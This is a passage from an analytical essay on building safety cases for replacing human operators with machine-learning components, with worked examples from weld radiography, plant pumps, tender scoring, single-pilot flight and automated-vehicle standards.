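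Films of defective welds also show plenty of sound metal, so the models have probably learned something about what it looks like. But films of sound welds may have scratches, processing marks and harmless changes in thickness that resemble defects, and only a test on such films can show how the software responds to them. This test should not be hard to arrange, because films of sound welds are plentiful. ONR notes that examples of defects are scarce because manufacturing quality is high.

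If the component meets its target on some welds but not on others, the dutyholder can narrow the operating domain, for example by leaving the thickest pipes to the radiographer. The dutyholder must first know from the test results where the component is weak.

### Failures, changes and responsibility

ONR places the weld proposal within defence in depth, but does not list the protections that would catch a defect after the software has missed it. The radiographer's review of a sample of cleared films adds little protection. If the radiographer reviews one cleared film in ten and finds 90 per cent of the defects in that sample, the probability of missing a defect falls only from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.091. The sample is more useful as a continuing measurement of how often the software is wrong.

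If nothing else would catch a missed defect, or if the other inspections tend to miss the same defects, the fifth premise is false and the safety claim depends entirely on the component. NCC Group's doubts about very low failure probabilities then become decisive. The dutyholder could respond by adding a different kind of inspection, such as ultrasound.

The sixth premise can fail without anyone changing the software. ONR warns that shifts in the data, as well as planned upgrades, can invalidate earlier evidence, and it wants dutyholders to have a way of deciding which changes require new tests. The weld proposal already includes one possible change, in which robots might eventually weld and machine the metal while the software inspects it. If the premise is false, an approval that was right when the dutyholder obtained it later becomes wrong, perhaps without anyone noticing.

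For the last premise, ONR expects dutyholders to compare an AI system with the alternatives. An obvious alternative is to keep the radiographer on every film and add the software as a second reader. If each missed 10 per cent of defects independently, together they would miss 1 per cent. In practice both would probably struggle with the faintest defects, so the benefit would be smaller. To justify replacing the radiographer, the dutyholder would still need to show that the cost of keeping them was grossly disproportionate to the extra defects found. ONR roughly estimates that the software would bring a benefit of £20 million on a typical new power station. If most of that comes from saving radiographers' time, the cost to weigh against the extra defects found is roughly £20 million. A component could fail this test even if it performed as well as the radiographer.

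The dutyholder remains legally accountable even if a supplier builds the component. If the supplier treats its training data or test results as trade secrets, the dutyholder has to answer for a component whose evidence it cannot examine. This should be less of a problem for the weld proposal, because its component is developed in-house.

### What the published methods cover

Several published methods help dutyholders to build parts of this argument. The most detailed is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York. It has six stages:

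1. Define what the component must do for the system to be safe.
2. Translate this into requirements that developers can measure on a model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made.
5. Verify the model on data that the development team has not used.
6. Deploy the model, test it in the real system and monitor it.

The first two stages derive a component's target from what is acceptable for the whole system. In the worked example, a car must stop at stop signs. Paterson and colleagues first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. The engineers can work out an acceptable chance of missing any one sign from this figure and the number of signs along the way. They then set requirements for individual video frames. The detector must find a sign in 95 per cent of the frames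 taken within 80 metres of it, and must report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames.

At 30 frames a second, a false report in 1 per cent of frames is 18 a minute, so the car must combine several frames before it decides to brake. If the developers average the 95 per cent figure over many signs, a detector could meet it by finding the same 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and always missing the twentieth. Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that the measurable requirements preserve the meaning of the original ones, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

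The third stage would probably have exposed the problem with the weld images, because developers must show that their data are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced. "Balanced" means that each class has enough examples, and there were no images of sound welds.

AMLAS is much weaker at identifying what the person contributed. Paterson and colleagues recognise that replacing human judgement means making explicit what is normally implicit, and they call this the biggest challenge. But AMLAS starts from a list of system safety requirements and assumes that an earlier process has identified them correctly. If the radiographer's habit of rejecting pale films is not on that list, none of the six stages is designed to find it. Engineers also have to use other guidance for the safety of the whole system.

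Adelard's templates start with the whole system. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the top claim into three parts, much as the nuclear project did: the requirements capture what is needed for safety, the system meets them at deployment, and it continues to meet them afterwards. The requirements must be well defined, complete and valid, and they are valid if they make the risk both tolerable and ALARP. Other templates cover hazard analysis, sensors that use machine learning, later changes to the system, and a monitor with several guards.

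The templates also provide for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a trial in which the weld software missed half of the lack-of-fusion defects. An undercutting defeater only removes the support for the claim. For example, the test included no sound welds, which removes the reason to believe that the software sorts films well but doesn't show that it sorts them badly. Writing defeaters into the safety case makes them harder for the dutyholder to overlook.

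Bloomfield and colleagues left the role of the human, including task analysis, to future work. This is a serious omission for a substitution, because a dutyholder would use task analysis to find out what the person does.

| Premise | ONR: three claims | Paterson and colleagues: AMLAS | Bloomfield and colleagues: templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Person's contributions | Implicit in "sufficiently defined" | Assumed from earlier work | Task analysis left to future work |
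| 2. Cover for each one | Implicit in "sufficiently defined" | Only what engineers allocate to the component | Requirements, but no task analysis |
| 3. Justified target | Implicit in "sufficiently defined" | Stages 1 and 2 | Based on tolerable risk |
| 4. Performance | Meets requirements initially | Stages 3 to 5 | Machine-learning sensor |
| 5. Tolerable, independent failures | No separate claim | Recovery measures in stage 6; the rest needs other guidance | Monitor and guards |
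| 6. Still true later | Meets requirements in the future | Stage 6 | Adaptation and change |
| 7. ALARP and accountability | Discussed, but not a separate claim | Needs other guidance | ALARP, with sign-off by dutyholders |

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, York researchers Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on AMLAS, propose a broader structure in which arguments are balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument considers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument joins the social, ethical and technical parts so that readers can trace them and see who is accountable. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, which includes attending to context and matching effort to risk.

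Habli and colleagues start from the whole system, so their argument can readily include the radiographer's unwritten tasks and the person accountable for the result. But it also has to suit AI systems of every degree of capability and autonomy, many of which replace nobody. A dutyholder would therefore need to add the parts specific to a substitution, most importantly a comparison between the AI system and the person who used to do the job.

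### "No worse than before"

A much shorter argument is that the old process was acceptable and the new one is no worse, so the new one is acceptable too. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, use an argument of this kind in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* for a pilot system that evaluates government tenders. The harm at stake is an unfair or wasteful contract rather than an injury, but someone could make the same argument about radiographs.

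Normally, two people score each bid independently and settle any discrepancy by discussing it or bringing in a third person. In the pilot, GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, replaced one of the two. Lee and colleagues gave it the bid and the scoring criteria but did not train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with the human reviewers. They measured consistency because nobody can say what the correct score for a bid is. On 200 synthetic cases, pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time, and a person paired with the model was inconsistent 2.8 per cent of the time. They conclude that the new process can be safely adopted.

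The difference is tiny. If the percentages are shares of the 200 cases, they correspond to 6 and 5.6 cases. Lee and colleagues also check that inconsistency stays below 5 per cent, but they apply this limit to the total rather than to the increase over the human pair. A person and a model could therefore pass with an inconsistency rate of 4.9 per cent, which is over 60 per cent higher than the rate for two people.

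A larger trial would not solve the main problem, which is that agreement does not measure correctness. Suppose that each reviewer only has to decide whether a bid has a serious flaw. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two reviewers' error rates, and let c be the share of bids on which both are wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

d = e₁ + e₂ − 2c.

Discussion can correct errors that show up as disagreements, but not the errors in c, because the reviewers agree on those. A low value of d may mean that both reviewers are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

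For example, two people review 200 bids, and each misses three serious flaws that the other finds. They disagree on six bids, or 3 per cent, and by discussing these they find all six flaws. A model then replaces the second person and misses the same three flaws as the first person. Disagreement falls from 3 per cent to zero, which is an improvement by the consistency measure, but three flawed bids now go through instead of none.

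The measure can also penalise a better reviewer, because a model that found flaws both people used to miss would disagree with its human partner more often and so might fail the test.

Agreement also doesn't measure harm. Two reviewers count as inconsistent if they differ over a trivial point, but as consistent if they both overlook a bidder's false safety certificate. Lee and colleagues' top claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one, but inconsistency is at most evidence about reliability. They chose this measure because they had no correct answers, which is a real constraint when judging value for money but less of one for factual matters. Since the cases were synthetic, they could have planted known flaws in some bids, such as missing documents or wrong totals, and counted how many each pair missed.

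A dutyholder with weld films has even less reason to rely on agreement between the software and the radiographer. It can find out which of them was right by making sample welds with deliberate defects, or by cutting welds open after both have read the films.

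## Safety work people do that the safety case does not list

A test on sample welds measures how well the software and the radiographer read films, but not the radiographer's other work. Under the first two premises, the dutyholder must identify that work and make sure that something covers it. The existing safety case is a poor guide to that work because its writers needed to list only the actions their claim depended on.

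### The task as written and the work as done

The task as written is what procedures, job descriptions and safety cases require of a person. The work as done is what the person does on a shift, and it usually includes more. In the pump example, the written task is to start the standby pump when the alarm sounds. A good operator might also notice that the main pump sounds rough the day before it fails, or question a colleague who is about to close the wrong valve. The operator might find another way to supply water if the standby pump will not start, or refuse to let maintenance begin while only one pump works. The work as done can also fall short of the written task, for instance if operators silence an alarm that often sounds for no reason.

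Around 2010, Helsinki planned to run its metro without drivers from 2014. Researchers studied the drivers' work beforehand, and *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) reports that it involved much more than driving the train and operating its doors. Automating only those two tasks would have left the rest of the work unassigned. The researchers used core-task analysis, which starts from what the work has to achieve instead of from a list of actions. According to an earlier paper on the same metro, *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), they interviewed drivers, observed them at work and then held a workshop on the findings.

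Task analysis misses unlisted safety work if the analyst relies on procedures, because breaking a written task into steps only reproduces what is written. To find this work, the analyst has to watch several crews, including at night and during maintenance, and ask them when they last stopped a job and why. For rare events, the analyst can simulate failures of the equipment that operators normally rely on and watch how the operators respond.

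Incident records are another source. For each event, the analyst can ask who noticed the problem, how, and what would have happened otherwise. But the records leave out most successes, since an operator who stops a colleague from closing the wrong valve has no incident to report. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, describe the same gap in airline data. The industry collects a lot of data on failures and errors but lacks data on the behaviour that produces routine success, so it bases design decisions on a small and unrepresentative sample.

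### An uncredited manual shutdown

Suppose that the pump operator would also do something that nobody wrote down. If the main pump stopped, the standby pump did not start and the automatic system failed to shut the plant down, the operator would see the temperature rising and shut the plant down by hand. Even after failing to start the standby pump, the operator would miss this second chance only one time in ten. The safety case gives no credit for the manual shutdown and puts the accident frequency at five in a million a year. The true frequency is

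0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0000005 a year,

or 0.5 in a million.

A component now takes over the pump task and fails with a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.05. In the safety case, the frequency falls to 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.001, or two in a million. If the operator has left the control room, nobody will shut the plant down by hand, so this is also the true frequency. The true risk is then four times what it was, although the safety case shows a 60 per cent reduction.

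| Arrangement | Accidents per million years in the safety case | True accidents per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 5 | 0.5 |
| Component, nobody to shut down by hand | 2 | 2 |
| Component, another person shuts down by hand | 2 | 0.2 |

Leaving out the manual shutdown was cautious while the operator was there, because it made the plant look more dangerous than it was. It becomes an error when the dutyholder uses the resulting figure as the baseline for a comparison. The dutyholder could still truthfully claim that the frequency is below ten in a million, but not that the plant is as safe as before.

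The dutyholder can see the problem with only a rough estimate of the hidden contribution. If the operator would miss the manual shutdown with probability m, the old frequency was 5m in a million. The component lowers this frequency only if m is above 0.4. If the operator would succeed more than three times in five, the apparent improvement is actually an increase in frequency.

Plant records would not show this contribution. The combination of failures that requires a manual shutdown occurs about once in 200,000 years, so the plant's operators have almost certainly never had to perform one. The analyst would have to ask them about it or run the whole sequence in a simulator.

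If the dutyholder gives the manual shutdown to someone else, as in the last row of the table, the new arrangement is at least as safe as the old one as long as this person misses no more than one shutdown in four. However, they would have to maintain a skill they almost never use.

Automation can also create work for people whose jobs it was not meant to change. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) examines the move from manual driving to trains that drive themselves with a driver still in the cab. In a Dutch simulation, traffic and network controllers had more work because information from the automatic trains did not fit their existing systems and procedures. This extra work makes controllers a poor choice to take over the driver's other tasks.

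### Flying the cruise with one pilot awake

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every passenger jet. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, with extra automation to make up for the absent pilot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants any rules that allow this to keep flights at least as safe as they are with two pilots. It commissioned a study of whether this is possible, which was completed in June 2025. The study covered cockpit automation generally, not just machine learning, but the researchers had to find out what the second pilot contributes and what could replace that contribution. These are the questions behind the first two premises.

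Pilots already fly alone for short periods. The rules allow one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to wake up fully. Under the proposal, a pilot would be alone for two hours or more at a time.

Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, compare the two arrangements in about 25 scenarios, such as an engine failure, bad weather ahead or a sick passenger. The scenarios come from four broad crew tasks: coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path and handling contingencies. For each scenario, they asked what would change if one of the pilots were asleep. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. Working through scenarios reveals contributions that belong to no single task, such as cross-checking between pilots, which came up in many of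 them.

#### Cross-checking

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports an experiment with nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew flew two scenarios in which the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot had to deal with a problem. In one, a passenger fell ill and eventually had a heart attack, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed. In 8 of the 18 flights, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to return to duty, and in four of those the crew later changed the choice.

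One of these pilots chose Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. He realised his mistake while explaining the decision to the captain, and the crew went to Faro instead. The captain had initially overlooked the closure too, so he helped mainly because the pilot had to explain the plan to him. An analyst listing the captain's duties could easily leave that out.

Another lone pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because of a second warning. Waiting for the captain could also delay a landing. One pilot kept flying towards Iceland until the captain was back on duty, although the aircraft was displaying a message to land as soon as possible.

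In every crew in the experiment, one pilot flew alone, so the results do not show how often two pilots together would make the same mistakes. Niedermeier and Buch describe their findings as qualitative and draw no conclusions about how likely each hazard is.

Zon and Roelen think aircraft systems could check some predictable actions, but current technology cannot check every decision. The lone pilot would have to check the rest, and a pilot who has overlooked an airport closure may well overlook it again.

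#### Noticing that a colleague is unwell

Airlines train pilots to watch each other for signs of incapacitation, which ranges from sudden death to a slight loss of alertness. In a simulation published in 1971, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice subtle incapacitation in a colleague. Zon and Roelen use this average as the standard a monitoring system would have to meet. They found no equipment that detects incapacitation as reliably as a second pilot, who can see that a colleague is pale or sweating and can ask what is wrong.

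Simons (2025) points out that a pilot who suddenly loses consciousness may be unable to wake the other pilot, so the aircraft would need a reliable way to raise the alarm. Cabin crew could look in, say, every 15 minutes. If incapacitation is equally likely at any moment, an average of 7.5 minutes would pass before the next visit, five times as long as a fellow pilot takes to notice it. Cabin crew might also miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights don't carry any.

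*Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) analyses survey answers from 6,300 pilots. On average, the pilots noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about once every 435 flight hours and took control because of it about once every 1,667 hours. The most common sign was closed eyes, and fatigue was the type of incapacitation pilots mentioned most.

These rates are very uncertain. The pilots chose whether to take part, relied on memory and had no definition of "subtle incapacitation", and some gave implausible numbers. They also reported taking control after a colleague's total incapacitation about 100 times per million hours, which is over 200 times the highest rate of medical incapacitation that Roelen and colleagues quote from earlier research (0.45 per million hours). Some pilots may have counted a sleeping colleague as totally incapacitated. The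 medical figure is also in doubt, because *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) attributes a rate of 0.45 per *ten* million hours to the same research.

Accident records are better evidence that the second pilot matters. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US data for 1980 to 1989, when a pilot became incapacitated on 51 scheduled airline flights and the other pilot landed safely every time. In another 32 cases, on charter and similar flights, 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. Charter aircraft differ from airliners in other ways, and automation is much better today than in the 1980s, so the figures do not show what would happen in a modern jet with a second pilot asleep on board.

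#### Waking up and taking over

People think less clearly just after waking. This effect, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure for the A350 flights therefore barred the returning captain from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes. Five of the nine captains broke this rule in the medical scenario, and six did in the hydraulic one. Some pilots said a fixed wait felt artificial and would not work on a real flight.

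A safety case that relied on the 15-minute wait would therefore assume that captains perform the task as written. Breaking the rule was not necessarily harmful in the simulator, where several captains reduced the other pilot's workload by calculating the landing distance. But these captains had been waiting elsewhere in the building and had not slept. A captain who had just woken might make mistakes in the same calculation, and Zon and Roelen warn that people judge their own sleep inertia poorly.

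In the other experiment, pilots did sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) tested five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator, starting at six in the morning after a short night (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*). For three crews, an airport closure ended the rest period early, and an engine fire broke out three minutes later. The other two crews completed the rest period, and the fire broke out 40 minutes after it ended.

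Crews with a newly woken pilot took 1.0 minutes on average to push the engine's fire button, compared with 0.9 minutes for the other crews. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so his colleague had to do both jobs. The experiment had so few crews that it could have missed a large effect. The woken pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure had also woken from light sleep, which probably made the test easier.

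Four of the five pilots who stayed awake reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Fischer and colleagues had no crews who flew normally throughout, so they could not tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone. After the airport closure, one lone pilot slowed his own work to give his colleague more time to wake up, but he later wondered whether such adjustments might lead to unsafe decisions elsewhere.

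#### Equivalence not demonstrated

Zon and Roelen conclude that one-pilot cruise cannot currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. The main obstacles are cross-checking, detecting incapacitation, and sleep inertia. They also mention that a pilot alone at the controls cannot go to the toilet.

This result leaves safety unproven but does not prove harm. Manufacturers told the researchers that the new aircraft would monitor the pilot and help with briefings and failures, but gave no design details, so the researchers could not estimate how well these systems would work. EASA limits the conclusion to current cockpit designs and to what the research covered, so a manufacturer with a better design could still make the case. But whoever proposes a substitution has to justify it, and until they do, the lack of proof is reason enough to keep the second pilot.

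EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots before anyone considers removing one. Testing in this order also helps with the first premise, because researchers can record each time the second pilot catches something the technology missed, without passengers having to depend on the technology alone.

### How often pilots put things right

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, has tried to quantify pilots' contribution to safety. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) uses data from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record what the crew does. The audits suggest that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights. From 2007 to 2016, the world's jets made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. ALPA calculates that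 pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed.

If human error contributes to 80 per cent of accidents, there are 629,000 / 0.8, or about 786,000, successful flights for each accident that human error contributes to. Pilots deal with a malfunction on a fifth of those flights, or about 157,000.

ALPA calls this a thought exercise, and it does not show that pilots prevented 157,000 accidents, because many malfunctions are minor and backup systems would have handled others. An observer can see what the pilot did but not what would have happened otherwise. If one malfunction in 1,000 would have caused an accident without the pilot, pilots prevent about 157 accidents for each one to which human error contributes. If the share is one in a million, they prevent only about 0.16. Pilots prevent as many accidents as human error contributes to if the share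 is one in 157,000, but nobody has measured the true share.

The observations are more useful for finding out what pilots do. A designer who wants to replace a pilot could check whether the new system would have handled each recorded malfunction. The records would soon include frequent minor problems, but they might miss the rarest and most dangerous ones.

### The errors that leave with the person

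People also cause accidents, and a component that replaces them removes their mistakes along with their help. Wilson (2016), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, notes that pilots' actions have historically caused most aircraft accidents, usually through inadvertent errors due to normal human limitations. Holbrook and colleagues report that human error contributes to up to 80 per cent of accidents, and that some use this figure to argue for removing human operators.

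The argument has some force, because a safety case may omit a person's harmful habits as well as helpful ones. A second pilot can distract the first or talk them out of a correct decision. But the 80 per cent figure does not mean that removing pilots would prevent 80 per cent of accidents. It includes accidents in which equipment failed first and the pilots mishandled it, and some of these would still happen with nobody on board. It also leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented.

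A dutyholder can sometimes guard against an operator's errors without removing the operator. According to conference slides published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2019), Britain's Train Protection and Warning System has removed much of the risk from trains that pass red signals. The system applies the brakes when a driver fails to stop, but the driver stays in the cab and can still notice a person on the track.

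In the pump example, suppose the operator causes a fifth of the main pump's stoppages by pressing the wrong button, and the component never does this. Stoppages then fall from 0.1 to 0.08 a year, and the accident frequency with the component is 0.08 × 0.02 × 0.001, or 1.6 in a million. This is down from 2 in a million but still over three times the 0.5 in a million that the operator achieved with the manual shutdown. To make up for losing the manual shutdown, stoppages would have to fall to 0.025 a year, so the operator would have to be causing three-quarters of them. If the operator would never have shut the plant down by hand, the true frequency before the change was 5 in a million, and the component reduces it by more than two-thirds.

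## What "as safe as a human" can mean

With the manual shutdown included, the pump component was safer than the operator assumed in the safety case but less safe than the actual operator in the control room. A dutyholder could correct this mismatch by measuring how well its operators perform. It would still have to choose a reference human, which is the real or defined human performance it compares the component against.

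### One component, six standards

Suppose five radiographers each read a fifth of a plant's films. Four of them miss 1, 3, 4 and 4 per cent of the serious defects. The fifth works nights, is often tired and misses 18 per cent. An ultrasonic inspection then finds two-thirds of the defects the radiographers miss. A component that could replace the radiographers misses 5 per cent.

| Standard | Share of defects it may miss | Does the component pass? |
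|---|---|---|
| Average of the present radiographers | 6% | Yes |
| Competent and careful radiographer (average without the tired one) | 3% | No |
| Best radiographer | 1% | No |
| Present radiographers plus ultrasound | 2% | Only if the ultrasound stays |
| Fixed risk target (from the plant's leak calculations) | 10% | Yes |
| ALARP | No set figure | Depends on the cost of doing better |

The average miss rate is a low standard here because one poor performer raises it, and the other four radiographers all do better. Having the component read the films would reduce misses on the night shift from 18 to 5 per cent but increase them on the day shift from 3 to 5 per cent.

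The best operator is hard to identify. If five equally skilled radiographers each miss 5 per cent of defects, and each takes a test with 40 defects, there is about an even chance that at least one finds all 40. The dutyholder might then expect a component to match a perfect score that was mostly luck.

Comparing the component with the whole present system means accounting for the ultrasound. If the ultrasound also finds two-thirds of the defects the component misses, about 1.7 per cent of defects get past both, slightly fewer than now. If the dutyholder drops the ultrasound because the component looks so capable, 5 per cent get through.

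A fixed risk target needs no reference human, so it can be used when nobody has measured how well the human operators perform. One railway version, minimum endogenous mortality, requires that a new technical system not add significantly to the death rate people already face. But a plant can meet a fixed target and still become more dangerous, as this one would if misses rose from 6 to 9 per cent. ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk, so a dutyholder needs one as well. A stop-sign detector that misses one sign in 200, for example, might be the best that anyone can build at a reasonable cost and still be far too dangerous to use.

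### "At least as good overall"

French railways have a rule called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), which means "overall at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe as the comparable existing one. Because the rule applies to the system overall, engineers may accept more risk in one place if they remove at least as much elsewhere.

The rule suits the replacement of one technical system by another, such as old signalling by new, but a learned component often replaces a person. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, therefore allows the comparison to be with human performance. The paper sets a target for a whole system, such as an underwater robot, then works out how often its image classifier can be allowed to fail by tracing how component failures combine into accidents.

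In automated driving, the corresponding idea is a "positive risk balance". ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, describes it as the expectation that automated vehicles will cause fewer crashes on average than drivers do. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) instead compares them with a "state of the art human-driven vehicle". If the cars now on the road injure 100 people per billion kilometres, and new cars with the latest driver aids injure 70, an automated car that injures 80 has a positive balance by the first definition but not the second.

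To estimate the risk, engineers can add up the situations that a vehicle meets:

R = e₁p₁s₁ + e₂p₂s₂ + … + eₙpₙsₙ,

where e is how often a situation arises, p is the probability of a crash in it, and s is the severity of the harm. The total can fall even if some of the terms rise. A situation that nobody listed adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is, so the estimate depends on the first premise as much as a weld inspector's replacement does.

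### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. In setting the principles, the secretary must aim for a standard "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and aim to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

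A careful and competent driver is a stricter comparison than an average one. Suppose that drivers have 1,000 injury crashes in a billion miles, and that drunk, drugged or distracted drivers cover 10 per cent of the miles but have 40 per cent of the crashes. The other drivers have 600 crashes in 900 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles, compared with 1.0 for all drivers. An automated fleet with 0.8 crashes per million miles is safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful ones.

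Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public and industry to choose between three standards. Of 89 respondents, 24 preferred "safer than the average human driver", 22 preferred "as safe as a competent and careful human driver" and 5 preferred "as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident". The other 38 wanted a variation or something else. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, proposed a standard based on a competent driver in a car with the most advanced driver assistance on sale. Others said that an automated bus should be compared with buses, which are much safer than road vehicles in general.

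The Law Commissions pointed out that regulators who adopted the average standard would be accepting an occasional crash of the kind that drunk drivers cause as a normal result of the technology, even though society prosecutes drunk drivers who kill people.

#### Where the law stands

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a June consultation on draft principles, sets a safety standard "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, not higher. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

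International rules use nearly the same words. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles both forbid "unreasonable" risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) notes that both define a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", but that neither defines risk itself.

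The draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, as quoted in the British consultation, requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support the regulation, according to UN News (2026). It cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's members on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News had wrongly reported in June that it would take effect in about a month.

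#### A driver described by behaviour

None of these texts gives a crash rate for a careful and competent driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, draft guidance for the new UN regulation would let manufacturers explain how they apply the concept. They could model a reference driver, list the behaviours expected of one, or combine the two, and no approach would be presumed better. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a reference human who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner.

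Britain has chosen to define the standard by a vehicle's behaviour, and its ten draft principles expect a vehicle to obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and so on. The UK government rejected a numerical target because for some years British roads will have too few self-driving vehicles to give statistically significant results. Collision records are also incomplete, and crash figures become available only after a vehicle is in use.

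These are good reasons not to require a crash rate before authorisation, but the government is then assuming that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will together be as safe as those drivers. An examiner can make a similar assumption about a learner after a short drive, because someone who stops for one pedestrian will almost certainly recognise another who is wearing a costume or carrying a mattress. Nobody can assume this of a learned component, because its behaviour on a test route is weaker evidence of how it will behave in situations the route did not include.

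### Deriving a vision requirement from what people can see

For a component that interprets images, developers can replace the vague reference human with measurements. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that if a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the component's either.

They took photographs and degraded them in eight ways, including blur, frost, noise and changes in brightness. To compare different kinds of damage, they measured the loss of visual quality as

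Δ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is a standard score for how much of the original's visual information survives. Δ runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for a total loss, and changes that people cannot see count as 0. About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether there was a car in them. Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by Δ and used a statistical test to find the point at which people did significantly worse than on the undamaged photographs.

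People were as accurate on frosted photographs as on clear ones up to Δ = 0.84, and they kept giving the same answers for both up to Δ = 0.91. A component's accuracy must therefore not fall for frosted images up to 0.84, and its answers must not become less consistent up to 0.91. Testers can check consistency without knowing the correct answers, which helps when they have only unlabelled images from the field.

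To test a component, they drew many samples of images and estimated the fall in accuracy with its uncertainty. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, noise reduced accuracy by 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence was

0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145.

The fall could therefore have been as large as 1.5 percentage points. A model could pass only if this upper limit was zero or less. None of the 13 models tested met the requirements at this level of confidence, though several came close and none had been trained on images that covered the whole human range.

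These requirements use people to set the range of image conditions a component must handle, but not how accurate it must be. A component only has to do as well on damaged images as it does on clear ones. One that recognises 70 per cent of cars in clear photographs and 70 per cent in frosted ones would pass, although people do far better on both. A safety case would need a separate claim about accuracy on clear images.

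The viewing time also matters. A fifth of a second is a fair basis for comparing human vision with a machine's, but a radiographer can study a film for minutes, and so can probably tolerate more image degradation than someone who glances at it. For the weld proposal, the developers would have to degrade real films, for example by making them progressively paler, and give qualified radiographers their normal time to read them. Otherwise the requirement would be too lenient.

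Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the work to 14 kinds of damage and 7,718 people, and compared accuracy directly. They did not let a component's strengths offset its weaknesses. Suppose that people identify 90 per cent of lightly damaged images and 60 per cent of badly damaged ones, while a component identifies 98 and 52 per cent. If both kinds are equally common, each averages 75 per cent. Shen and colleagues' index subtracts only the shortfall where people are ahead:

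1 − (0.5 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.95.

A component scores 1 only if it is at least as good as people at every level of damage. None of the models Shen and colleagues tested scored 1, although a few were slightly better than people at some levels. Newer models may do better, and the method would show whether they are better than people at every level or only on average.

### Fewer misses, but worse ones

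Suppose that over several years a plant's welds have 200 small defects and 10 large ones. Radiographers miss 40 of the small defects and none of the large. A machine-learning component misses 18 small defects and 2 large ones, both obvious to anyone who looks at the film. The component misses half as many defects in total, so it passes any standard that compares only the number of misses.

If a missed small defect causes a leak one time in 1,000, and a missed large one causes a leak one time in ten, the expected number of leaks is

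- 40 × 0.001 = 0.04 with the radiographers
- (18 × 0.001) + (2 × 0.1) = 0.218 with the component.

The component makes half as many errors as the human operator but causes over five times as many leaks. A dutyholder can avoid the mistake of judging safety by error count alone by weighting each error by its likely harm, or by setting a separate limit for large defects.

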